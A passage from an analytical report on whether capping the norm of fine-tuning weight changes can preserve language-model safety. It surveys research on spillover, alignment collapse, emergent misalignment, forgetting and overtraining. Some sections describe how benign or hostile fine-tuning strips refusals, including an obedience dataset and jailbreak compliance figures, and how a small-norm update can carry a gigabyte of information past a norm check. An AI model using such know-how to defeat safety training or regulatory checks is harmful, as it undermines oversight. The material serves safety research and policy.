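| Attention and MLP | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

That is a 60-fold increase for the linear model and 24-fold for the attention model. The overlap computed from the base models' gradients rose with the number of shared directions.

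Another set of experiments tested whether spillover mainly affects inputs close to the training examples. Input sets A and B had the same mean, but the inputs in B were more spread out and so typically further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew with this distance. In a linear model, the opening example explains this, since an update has more effect on an input vector with a larger norm.

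In the experiment closest to a norm limit, Awasthi and colleagues fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples with an L2 penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the populations shared many directions.

### What this means for a norm limit

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that regularisation cannot prevent spillover. That is too strong if it is taken to cover every penalty or cap, since a cap of zero would prevent all spillover by preventing all fine-tuning. Between zero and the distance that training would otherwise cover, a cap still has some effect. In the linearised model, spillover is ½ΔᵀKΔ, so a limit of ε on the norm keeps it below

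½ × (largest eigenvalue of K) × ε²

In the opening example, with other inputs twice as long as the training example, the largest eigenvalue is 200² = 40,000. Tightening the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the maximum spillover from 2 to 0.02, but it also reduces the maximum increase in the output on the training example from 1 to 0.1. The change on the longer input is still twice the intended change.

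A bound small enough to prevent the spillover may also prevent the edit. The full edit requires ε to be at least ‖r‖/σ, and at that value the theorem guarantees some spillover if γ is above zero.

A norm limit can even rule out the better of two updates. Suppose the training example is (60, 80), which has length 100, and the fine-tuner wants to raise the model's output on it by 1 without changing its output on (200, 0). The shortest update that does the first is (0.006, 0.008), which has norm 0.01 but changes the output on (200, 0) by 1.2. The update (0, 0.0125) achieves the same edit and leaves the output on (200, 0) unchanged, but its norm is 25 per cent larger. A limit of 0.011 would therefore allow the first update and forbid the second. Gradient descent would also produce the first, because it finds the shortest solution. Finding the second requires a method that constrains the direction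 of the update.

A norm limit is more useful when training moves the weights further than the task requires. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They used LoRA, varied the strength of an L2 penalty, and measured how far the trainable weights moved. Without a penalty, the distance was 0.96 and accuracy was 79.7 per cent. A moderate penalty cut the distance to 0.35 and left accuracy at 79.6 per cent, so the unpenalised update was much longer than the task required. The strongest penalty cut the distance to 0.28, but accuracy fell to 74.6 per cent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did not measure spillover, so their results don't show how much spillover the shorter updates avoided.

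They also found that stronger penalties generally kept the fine-tuned model closer to its linear approximation. A tight norm limit may therefore bring a model closer to meeting the spillover theorem's conditions.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem covers squared loss and gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with cross-entropy loss and optimisers such as Adam. Awasthi and colleagues used Adam in their experiments, which suggests that the result does not depend closely on the optimiser. They expect the argument to extend to other training algorithms that keep the weights close to their starting values, but have not proved it.

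The guarantee also weakens as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least disruptive direction in the whole tangent space. Adding one example whose gradient has no effect on the other inputs reduces γ to zero, even though the remaining examples cause as much spillover as before. Having many outputs adds to the problem, because m examples with k outputs each can give the tangent space m × k dimensions. A language model may compute 100,000 scores for each token it predicts, so ten single-token examples could span up to a million directions. γ is above zero only if every one of those directions affects the other inputs.

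The theorem also requires the edit to be "small enough", which can be a severe restriction. For nonlinear models, the permitted edit size shrinks with the fourth power of the smallest singular value of J_S, which is close to zero when two training examples have nearly the same gradient. A dataset with near-duplicates could therefore fall outside the theorem. The theorem guarantees less for large datasets, but this doesn't mean that they cause less spillover.

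Experiments on real language models support the broader point that direction matters. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) measures spillover as the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on a reference set of prompts. For a small update Δ, this is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. The formula has the same form as the squared-loss one, with F in place of K. In tests on a seven-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, predicted drift ranked the runs in much the same order as measured KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for fine-tuning on medical questions and 0.67 for fine-tuning on emotional-support conversations.

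Spillover was also harder to avoid in the medical task than in the emotional support task. By Jung and colleagues' measure, 77 per cent of the candidate medical examples helped with the target task partly through directions that also affected the reference behaviour, compared with 8 per cent of the emotional support examples. In the medical task, choosing training data to limit drift reduced the damage to truthfulness scores but gave the smallest improvement in medical accuracy of the five selection methods tested. In the emotional support task, scores on mathematics problems rose under every method, so spillover is not always harmful.

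Some of the behaviour change outside the training task also seems to have little to do with what the training data teaches. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, a 2026 paper, training Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to encourage no particular trait shifted its traits about half as much as training on one trait typically shifts the others.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. They add that confirming this would take more detailed experiments on large language models.

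### When the path bends towards unsafe directions

If γ is zero, the theorem guarantees no spillover. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning can erode safety even when its initial direction has almost no effect on safety.

They too treat the damage from a small update as ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F computed on prompts that test a safety skill such as refusing harmful requests. They assume F is large in only a few directions, in which case a random update will almost always have little component in those directions. Suppose F has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and is zero in every other direction, in a model with seven billion weights. An update of norm 0.1 along the sensitive direction causes damage of ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5. A random update of the same norm causes damage of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ on average. This matches the earlier finding that random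 noise harms models far less than chosen changes do.

Fine-tuning does not move in a random direction, nor in a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the base model and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the update is approximately

Δ ≈ −t × g + ½t² × Hg

If g points partly along the sensitive directions, movement along them grows with t and the damage grows with t². If g avoids them, the first term does no damage, but the curvature in the second term can still bend the path towards them. Movement along them then grows with t², and the damage with t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16 instead of 4. Springer and colleagues conclude that steering the first steps away from the sensitive directions offers only temporary protection.

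The published proof of the t⁴ law has a gap because it leaves an error term that may be as large as t³, which is bigger than t⁴ for small t (when t is 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001). The law may hold under stronger assumptions that make this error vanish, but the published proof does not establish it.

If damage follows this law, norm limits look fairly promising for ordinary fine-tuning. Early in training, the distance moved is roughly proportional to t, so halving the permitted distance would cut the damage by a factor of 16. However, a hostile fine-tuner would have no reason to follow the curved path and could move straight along a sensitive direction.

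In both theories, damage depends on the direction of the update as well as its size, but the theories apply to different situations. Awasthi and colleagues assume overlap from the start and treat curvature as a small error. Springer and colleagues focus on cases where the initial overlap is negligible and curvature causes the damage. They acknowledge the simpler case of immediate overlap but think it needs little further analysis.

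#### Evidence for immediate overlap and for curvature

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.2-3B's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 mathematics problems and to 3.65 after 100 examples of bad medical advice. They then used an approximation of ΔᵀFΔ to compute an overlap score for each finished update. The overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning, but did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA.

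This supports the part of their account that resembles Awasthi and colleagues'. It does not test the part about curvature, because they did not check whether damage grew with t⁴ or measure Hg, which they thought would take too much computation. The overlap score also increases with the square of the update's norm, so a high score may reflect a larger update as well as a more dangerous direction.

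*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct view of the path by tracking the weights during training. It defines a "danger" direction as the weight change produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions, its weights moved along this direction from the start, quickly at first and then more slowly. Curvature alone would have produced a slow start followed by acceleration. Most of the decline in safety, however, came late. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved 6 units along the danger direction, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. This looks like immediate overlap combined with a region around the base model where safety is fairly stable. The test is indirect, though, because the danger direction need not match the most sensitive directions of F.

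*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, at the first optimiser step, training on narrow harmful data engages a set of directions already present in the model.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether fine-tuning preserves safety if its initial direction avoids conflict with it. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6 per cent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca raised this to 76 per cent, while using examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data raised it to 53 per cent. The initial direction therefore matters, but it does not explain the whole increase. The rest could come from curvature or from overlap that the selection method failed to remove.

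Guo and colleagues agree that safety is sensitive to only a few directions, but disagree about how sharp those directions are in the aligned model. In their measurements, safety training reduced the sharpness roughly 100-fold across most layers. Benign fine-tuning then increased it again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one. Some of the initial reduction is expected because they measured sharpness from the gradients of refusals, which shrink once a model refuses reliably. Still, if sharpness changes this much during training, a limit based on measurements of the base model could underestimate the damage from later steps.

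There may also be no separate set of safety directions for fine-tuning to avoid. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of the weight changes produced by alignment training, fine-tuning on harmful data, and fine-tuning on mathematics. The harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. If useful and harmful training rely on many of the same directions, shrinking the update will tend to restrict both.

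## How norm limits relate to learning rate and overfitting

A norm limit restricts how far the finished weights can be from the original ones, but a fine-tuner doesn't normally set this distance directly. It depends on choices such as the learning rate, η, which scales each step, and the number of steps, T. Engineers already adjust these settings, and sometimes penalise the distance itself, to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. A regulator might ask whether a limit on the learning rate would be a simpler way to achieve the same effect as a norm limit, and whether the evidence that small weight changes reduce overfitting also shows that they are safe.

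### From learning rate to distance

In plain gradient descent, each step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate η, so a steep loss produces a long step. Adam instead divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This largely cancels out the gradient's scale, so each weight moves by roughly η per step, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and η = 10⁻⁵, one step has a Frobenius norm of about 4,096 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.041.

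The total after 1,000 steps depends on how well the steps agree. If every weight keeps moving the same way, the distances add up:

‖Δ‖ ≈ 4,096 × η × T = 41

If the steps point in random directions, most of the movement cancels, and the distance grows only with the square root of T:

‖Δ‖ ≈ 4,096 × η × √T = 1.3

(Adam also averages recent gradients. This shortens individual steps when the gradients disagree but makes neighbouring steps more alike, so the total hardly changes.)

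If the base matrix has a norm of 82, as in the earlier example with weights of around 0.02, the relative norm is 50 per cent in the first case and 1.6 per cent in the second, even though the learning rate and number of steps are the same. Real runs usually fall in between, because training examples pull the weights partly in a common direction and partly against each other. Most runs also reduce the learning rate during training. A cosine schedule that falls from 10⁻⁵ to zero would cut the norm of the change in the first case from 41 to about 20.

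A limit on the learning rate does not determine the norm of the weight change. Under a norm limit of 5 on this matrix, a run whose steps all point in the same direction reaches the boundary after 122 steps, and a random walk reaches it after about 15,000. Lowering η does not keep a fine-tuner who trains for longer inside the limit, because when steps are small, halving η and doubling T leads to nearly the same weights. Conversely, a training program can use a high learning rate and still comply by pulling the weights back whenever they cross the boundary. An inspector can calculate the norm from the weights before and after fine-tuning, but cannot recover the learning rate from them.

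Runs that end at the same distance can also have changed the weights in quite different ways. Thirty-two steps in exactly the same direction give a norm of 1.3, the same as 1,000 steps in random directions. The first update is entirely a change that the training examples agree on, while the second is mostly noise.

By the same arithmetic, one full-sized Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on seven billion weights has a length of √(7 × 10⁹) × 10⁻⁵ = 0.84. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured a distance of only 0.071 between the chat model and the version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful requests. A whole-model limit tight enough to exclude that version would also rule out a single ordinary step of full fine-tuning.

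#### Learning rates in LoRA

LoRA has more settings that affect the distance. It writes the fine-tuned matrix as

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where r is the rank, α is a multiplier that the fine-tuner chooses, and A and B are the two thin matrices that training adjusts. B usually starts at zero, so the update does too. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the starting values, multiplier, rank and learning rate together determine the size of the update. Implementations don't even agree on the multiplier. Some divide α by r and others by √r, which makes a 16-fold difference at rank 256.

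Thinking Machines show that, with an idealised version of Adam, dividing α by ten and multiplying B's learning rate by ten leaves the training run unchanged. The two runs end with exactly the same update despite the tenfold difference in B's learning rate.

"LoRA Without Regret" also reports that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, with a factor of 9.8 in a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models. The paper does not fully explain this, but the first steps of the two methods have similar norms at these rates. With rank 16, α = 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and random initial entries of about 1/64 in A, LoRA's first step changes a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by about 0.05 in Frobenius norm, close to the 0.041 for full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵. A rule that capped the learning rate at 10⁻⁵ would therefore hamper ordinary LoRA while allowing full fine-tuning with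 steps of nearly the same norm.

### Weight decay, L2-SP and projection

Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the base model, so it does not limit the norm of the weight change. With decay strength λ and learning rate η, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, even if the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. With λ = 0.1 and η = 10⁻⁵, decay alone moves a matrix of norm 82 by 0.08 in 1,000 steps. With η = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, it moves the matrix by 7.8, which would exceed the limit of 5 used above.

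In LoRA, weight decay has the opposite effect. LoRA freezes the base weights, so decay shrinks only A and B. That pulls the update towards zero and the model back towards its base.

L2-SP, the penalty that Li and colleagues introduced in 2018, pulls towards the base model in full fine-tuning as well. Instead of minimising the training loss alone, the fine-tuner minimises

training loss + λ × (‖W₁ − W₁⁰‖² + … + ‖W_L − W_L⁰‖²)

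where W_j⁰ is the base matrix of layer j and the norms are Frobenius norms. Projection instead enforces a hard cap. After each step, the training program replaces the weights W of a layer with

W₀ + (W − W₀) / max(1, ‖W − W₀‖/ε)

The limit leaves an update unchanged if its norm is at most ε, and otherwise scales it down to norm ε without changing its direction. With ε = 0.25, a diagonal update with entries 0.3 and 0.4 has norm 0.5, so the limit halves its entries to 0.15 and 0.2.

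A model with a single weight shows why the penalty is not a cap. Suppose the base weight is 0, the best weight for the new task is d, and the training loss is ½(w − d)². With λ = ½, the penalised loss is lowest at w = d/2, so the weight moves by 5 if d is 10 and by 50 if d is 100. A cap of 5 would limit the change to 5 in both cases.

The penalty also acts unevenly across weights. If one weight matters nine times as much to the new task, making its loss ½ × 9 × (w − 10)², it moves to 9 under the same penalty. One that matters a ninth as much moves only to 1. So L2-SP mostly holds back changes that do little for the new task, whether or not they would damage the model's existing behaviour. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) addresses this by giving each LoRA weight its own penalty, heavier where the loss on earlier tasks curves more sharply.

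#### Which works better for accuracy

Gouk and colleagues compared penalties and caps by fine-tuning two image classifiers on seven small datasets, including photographs of aircraft, pets and flowers. On the aircraft, the larger network reached 51.8 per cent accuracy without a constraint, 60.2 per cent with the L2-SP penalty and 69.6 per cent with a Frobenius-norm cap on each layer. It reached 72.0 per cent with a cap on a different norm, the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of the matrix. When they varied the strictness of the limits, the network could not learn the task under very tight limits and overfit under very loose ones.

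Li and Zhang repeated the comparison on seven datasets, including some from the earlier comparison, and L2-SP beat the Frobenius-norm cap on five. In some cases, the gains over unconstrained fine-tuning were also much smaller than before. On the aircraft photographs, accuracy was 74.0 per cent without a distance constraint, 74.1 per cent with L2-SP and 74.9 per cent with the cap. Their unconstrained baseline used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. Early stopping may already have had some of the effect of a distance limit, although other differences in training could also explain the higher baseline.

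Ordinary weight decay was not a good substitute for L2-SP in these tests. On photographs of dogs, for example, weight decay reached 83.0 per cent and L2-SP reached 89.0 per cent, though the two were close on several other datasets.

### Bounds on overfitting that grow with distance

Both studies also prove that staying close to the pre-trained weights limits overfitting. The proofs predate most work on fine-tuning chat models, but they are the clearest theoretical case for limiting distance.

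Gouk and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of the permitted networks, a measure of how well they can fit labels that someone assigned by flipping coins. A set of networks that fits random labels well can also fit accidents in real data. With high probability, the average loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by at most twice this complexity plus a small term. For a chain of matrices with ReLU activations, their bound has the form

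constant × (D₁/B₁ + … + D_L/B_L) × (2B₁ × … × 2B_L) / √m

Here D is the distance each layer may move, B is a cap on the layer's Frobenius norm, and m is the number of training examples. Halving every D halves the bound, as would using four times as many examples.

The second bracket makes the bound far too large to use on a model of realistic size. With 32 matrices of norm 82, it comes to about 10⁷¹, which no feasible amount of data or tightening of D could offset. As in the earlier bounds on outputs, the product of layer norms outweighs the effect of the limit. The theorem still predicts that shorter distances mean less overfitting, and the experiments on image classifiers broadly support this.

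Li and Zhang use a PAC-Bayesian argument. As in randomised smoothing, it replaces the base and fine-tuned models with two clouds of noisy models, with noise of scale σ in each weight. The KL divergence between the clouds measures how much the fine-tuned model depends on its training data. It equals

‖Δ‖² / (2σ²)

For any loss between 0 and 1, a standard form of the PAC-Bayesian theorem then bounds the gap between the noisy model's average loss on new examples and on its n training examples by roughly √(KL/2n). This bound grows in proportion to ‖Δ‖, which a whole-model norm limit caps.

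To get a result for the fine-tuned weights without noise, Li and Zhang must choose σ small enough that the noise barely changes the network's output. How small σ must be depends on the product of the layer norms, so their bound also depends on that product.

One can keep the noise and avoid the product by measuring how much noise the model tolerates. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues put this at about 0.003 per weight. The weight change in their Alpaca run had a length of 3.14, which gives a KL divergence of about 548,000. With some 50,000 training examples, the bound permits a gap of 2.3, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. The 2026 criticism of equal noise in every weight applies here too, because a few sensitive directions force the noise to be small everywhere.

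#### Wrong labels

Li and Zhang also tested what a distance cap stops a network from learning. They took photographs of indoor scenes, replaced a fraction of the training labels with random ones, and fine-tuned an image classifier on the result. These were the accuracies on correctly labelled test images:

| Share of random labels | No distance cap | Frobenius-norm cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
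| 40% | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| 60% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 80% | 27.1% | 30.2% |

Without a cap, accuracy on the test images rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell. The network first learned what the correct labels had in common, then began to memorise the wrong ones. The cap may help because learning a shared pattern takes one change to the weights, while memorising random labels takes a separate change for each, so a tight limit on the total change favours the shared pattern.

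Li and Zhang also found that the later layers of their networks moved much further than the early ones. When every layer had the same cap, only the last layers reached it. So they let the cap grow from layer to layer, and they also added a method for correcting suspicious labels. The combination outperformed the uniform cap at every noise level.

### Forgetting

More recent studies look at forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had. Forgetting is closer to what a norm limit is meant to prevent, because it affects behaviour that fine-tuning should not change.

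Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a bound on how much a model can forget in one step of plain gradient descent. If ℓ is the loss on the current batch of training examples, the increase in the loss on old tasks is at most

C₁ × η × √ℓ + C₂ × η² × ℓ

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof first bounds the length of the step. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities, and that gap is at most √(2ℓ). A step's length is therefore at most a constant times η × √ℓ. The proof then assumes that the old-task loss can rise only so steeply as the weights move. Applied to the whole update at once, the same assumption would give a bound in terms of ‖Δ‖, much like premise 2. It has the same weakness too: nobody has measured the constants, and they may be enormous.

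The bound suggests taking smaller steps when the loss is high. Prashant and colleagues' method, FINCH, does so by making the learning rate proportional to 1/√ℓ, up to a maximum. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. They tested it on tasks for which the base models were poorly prepared, such as following instructions in Galician and learning facts about 200 fictitious authors. On the authors task, Qwen3-4B gave these results, with forgetting measured as the average change on four general benchmarks:

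| Method | Accuracy on new task | Change on old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| L2 penalty on distance | 83.5% | −5.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

The distance penalty prevented almost half of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task, which supports limiting distance. But FINCH prevented all of the forgetting without penalising distance. A small learning rate also reduced forgetting, but mainly by preventing learning. Across two models and three tasks, FINCH cut total forgetting by 93 per cent.

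The theory only partly explains this success. In plain gradient descent, a high loss can lead to long steps, which the schedule then shortens. But the experiments used AdamW, which already rescales gradients so that the length of a step depends much less on the size of the gradient. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The rescaling may also explain why gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, did so little in their tests. Reducing the maximum length a hundredfold lowered forgetting on Qwen3-4B only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

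They also tried averaging the base and fine-tuned weights equally, which halves the length of the update. The averaged Qwen model lost 15.7 points on the old tasks, more than the model from standard fine-tuning, so averaging with the base model does not always prevent forgetting. The result does not show that halving an update makes forgetting worse, because they chose training settings separately for each method and the update they halved may have been much longer to begin with.

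#### Concentrated and spread-out updates

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) directly tests whether updates of equal norm cause equal forgetting. It studies "intruder dimensions", which earlier work had linked to forgetting and which can appear when LoRA adds a strong new direction to a weight matrix. A matrix's singular vectors are directions ranked by how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along them. An intruder is a singular vector near the top of the fine-tuned matrix's ranking that resembles none of the base matrix's singular vectors.

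A new direction stands out from the existing ones only if it is strong enough. Xie and Alanwar use random matrix theory to calculate, from the base matrix alone, how large the update's spectral norm must be for an intruder to appear. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82 per cent of 9,840 scans of individual matrices. Giving every matrix the median measured threshold for its own LoRA run is equally accurate by this measure, but it requires measurements after training and cannot rank matrices by risk, which the theory did fairly well.

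The experiment most relevant to norm limits strengthened a rank-256 LoRA update for Mistral-7B, either only in the matrices above their thresholds or only in those below, and matched the total Frobenius norm of the two versions. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, started at 4.9 on Wikipedia text. The version strengthened above the thresholds raised it to 9,340, which means the model had stopped producing sensible predictions, while the other version raised it to 39. On Qwen2.5-7B the difference was much smaller, with increases of 4.20 and 2.69 respectively.

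The theory also explains why full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders. In Xie and Alanwar's runs, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 390 directions per matrix, and the strongest new direction had less than 1 per cent of the strength needed to produce an intruder. A Frobenius-norm limit restricts this kind of update and a concentrated LoRA update equally if their total sizes match.

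Adjusting the total size of the update is still useful within a single model and method. Halving the learning rate of the Mistral run reduced its increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 without lowering accuracy on mathematics problems. It also cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91 to 27 per cent. Setting a separate strength for each matrix according to its threshold also helped, but scaling down the whole update by a similar amount worked about as well. For Qwen, the standard settings had raised perplexity by only 0.35, so halving the learning rate could bring little improvement. The right size therefore depends on the base model, as the same recipe produced intruders in 91 per cent of Mistral's matrices but in none of OLMo-2's.

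### Longer pre-training makes models more sensitive

The tolerable distance may also shrink as developers train base models for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call the resulting problem catastrophic overtraining. Beyond some point, more pre-training makes the model worse after fine-tuning, even though it keeps improving the base model.

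"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" compares versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different stages of pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction-following and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a version trained on half as many tokens. The paper did not find the effect in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

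The public versions also differed in their learning rates at the time of saving, which could have affected the result. To rule this out, Springer, Goyal and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, performance degraded more in the models with more pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same trend. As the arithmetic above shows, a fixed learning rate only roughly fixes the distance the weights move, but the noise experiment holds the size of the change constant.

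A simple mathematical model suggests why this happens. Suppose that a network is the product of two d × d matrices, and that pre-training learns the features of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the loss by s², but it also makes the loss more sensitive to noise in the weights. If every weight receives noise of scale γ, this adds 2dγ²s to the expected loss. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added loss is 0.5s. Learning a feature of strength 2 reduces the loss by 4 and adds back 1, so it still helps the noisy model. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 reduces the loss by only 0.09 and adds back 0.15, so it makes the noisy model worse.

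Springer, Goyal and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. They also prove that penalizing distance delays the point at which more pre-training becomes harmful, but worsens performance on the new task. This gives some support for limiting distance. These results also mean that a regulator who has found a suitable ε for one model cannot assume it will suit a successor of the same size with more pre-training. Pre-training has tended to increase, from 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2-7B to 15 trillion for Llama-3-8B.

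Model size may have the opposite effect, since Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger Qwen models tolerated more noise. The overtraining experiments measured general ability, not safety, so they do not show whether refusals become more fragile at the same rate.

### Training settings and the loss of safety

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. With the settings from earlier studies, the model complied with 16.0 per cent of the requests. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, number of batches per step and number of passes through the data reduced this to 4.6 per cent, and the model's score for following ordinary instructions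 rose slightly. On Alpaca, the best settings reduced compliance from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent.

They reduced it further, to 2.7 per cent on Dolly and 3.1 per cent on Alpaca, with a moving average of the weights. After each step, the new average is η′ times the old average plus 1 − η′ times the current weights. They credit the averaging with preserving safety knowledge from the original model. That explanation is hard to accept because, under the published formula with η′ = 0.25, the value that worked best in their comparison, the original weights' direct share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps. The benefit may come from smoothing out the steps, or the code they ran may have differed from the formula.

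Several of their findings fit the idea behind a norm limit. Across their runs, models that moved further from the original weights tended to comply with more harmful requests. Random noise of 0.004 per weight removed the model's refusals, while its general performance declined only slowly. Mixing the original weights back into a fine-tuned model lowered harmful compliance and kept general performance fairly steady.

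But the most direct test was disappointing. An L2 penalty on weight changes reduced compliance on Dolly only from 16.0 to 14.4 per cent, and on Alpaca it made no difference. In both cases the model also became worse at following instructions. A heavier penalty might have protected safety better, but presumably at a further cost to usefulness. The correlation with distance may therefore arise partly because the same settings that shorten an update also change its direction, for example by averaging out the peculiarities of individual batches. (LoRA reduced compliance to 3.7 per cent. Kim, Kwak and colleagues attribute this to a constraint on the norm of the update, but LoRA constrains its rank.)

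The training data mattered at least as much as the settings. The model complied with 0.2 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 50,000 Orca examples, compared with 18.5 per cent after fine-tuning on a similar number of Alpaca examples.

The figure of under 5 per cent also comes only from plainly worded requests, and any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "illegal" counted as safe. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the well-tuned model still complied with 49 per cent, down from 58 per cent with the original settings. Tuning helped other models but left them less safe, with compliance falling from 63 to 13 per cent for a Qwen model and from 49 to 18 per cent for a Phi model.

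Good settings also don't protect against a fine-tuner who wants an obedient model, because that person can keep the standard settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues included a dataset of just ten examples that train a model to be absolutely obedient. It raised harmful compliance to 46 per cent with standard settings, but the figure was zero with better ones.

### Why less overfitting does not mean less danger

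A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind. Closing that gap means that whatever the model learned carries over to new inputs, which can be good or bad depending on what the fine-tuner taught it.

Suppose someone trains a chat model to comply with 500 harmful requests. If the model overfits badly, it memorises the 500 answers and still refuses new harmful requests. If it generalises well, it also complies with harmful requests it has never seen, which makes it more dangerous even though the gap between its training and test performance is smaller. If the dataset instead taught the model to refuse such requests, generalising well would make it safer.

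In the experiment with wrong labels, the distance cap made it harder for the classifier to memorise random labels but still let it learn what the correct ones had in common. This suggests that a norm limit hinders memorisation more than it hinders learning a shared pattern. Unlike random labels, examples of harmful compliance share a simple pattern, answering instead of refusing, so a norm limit might do little to stop a model from learning it.

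The PAC-Bayesian bound gave no guarantee for the Alpaca run, whose update had a length of 3.14, but it does give one for the run on AdvBench's harmful requests, whose update had a length of only 0.071. With the same noise scale of 0.003, the KL divergence for the AdvBench run is about 280. If that run used all 520 requests, then with 95 per cent confidence the noisy model's rate of compliance with new requests of the same kind is at most 53 percentage points below its rate on the training requests. A noisy model that complied with every training request would then comply with at least 47 per cent of new ones. A shorter update that achieved the same compliance in training would raise that minimum.

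## Whether a norm limit restricts capabilities

Premise 3 of the argument for norm limits is that dangerous capabilities and dispositions require a large change in the weights. For capabilities, this depends largely on whether the base model already has the ability. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that the base model has but does not normally use. For example, a model that has read millions of worked maths solutions may still do badly on a maths test because it answers immediately instead of working through the steps, and a little fine-tuning can change that habit. But if the model's training data contained nothing about a company's private archive, fine-tuning has to teach it the contents.

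The earlier experiment with wrong labels suggested that a distance cap hinders memorisation more than it hinders learning a shared pattern. For the same reason, a norm limit should restrict teaching more than elicitation. Writing out the steps is a single habit that helps with every maths question, whereas unrelated facts each need a separate change. Suppose each fact's change has a norm of 0.01 and the changes are perpendicular to one another. Learning N facts then takes an update of norm 0.01 × √N, which is 0.1 for 100 facts and 10 for a million. If the habit also takes a change of norm 0.01, a limit of 1 would easily allow it, but the model could learn at most 10,000 facts. Real facts overlap, so the square root is only a rough guide.

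### How much information fits inside a small norm

One might hope that a small norm simply leaves no room for much new knowledge, but the arithmetic of stored weights rules this out.

Take a model with 8 billion weights, each around 0.02 in size, so that the norm of the whole model is √(8 × 10⁹) × 0.02 ≈ 1,790. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Now move every weight up or down by one such step. The norm of the update is

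√(8 × 10⁹) × 0.00012 ≈ 11

or 0.6 per cent of the base norm. Each choice between up and down records one bit, so the update can encode 8 billion bits. That is a gigabyte, enough for about 170 million words of plain text.

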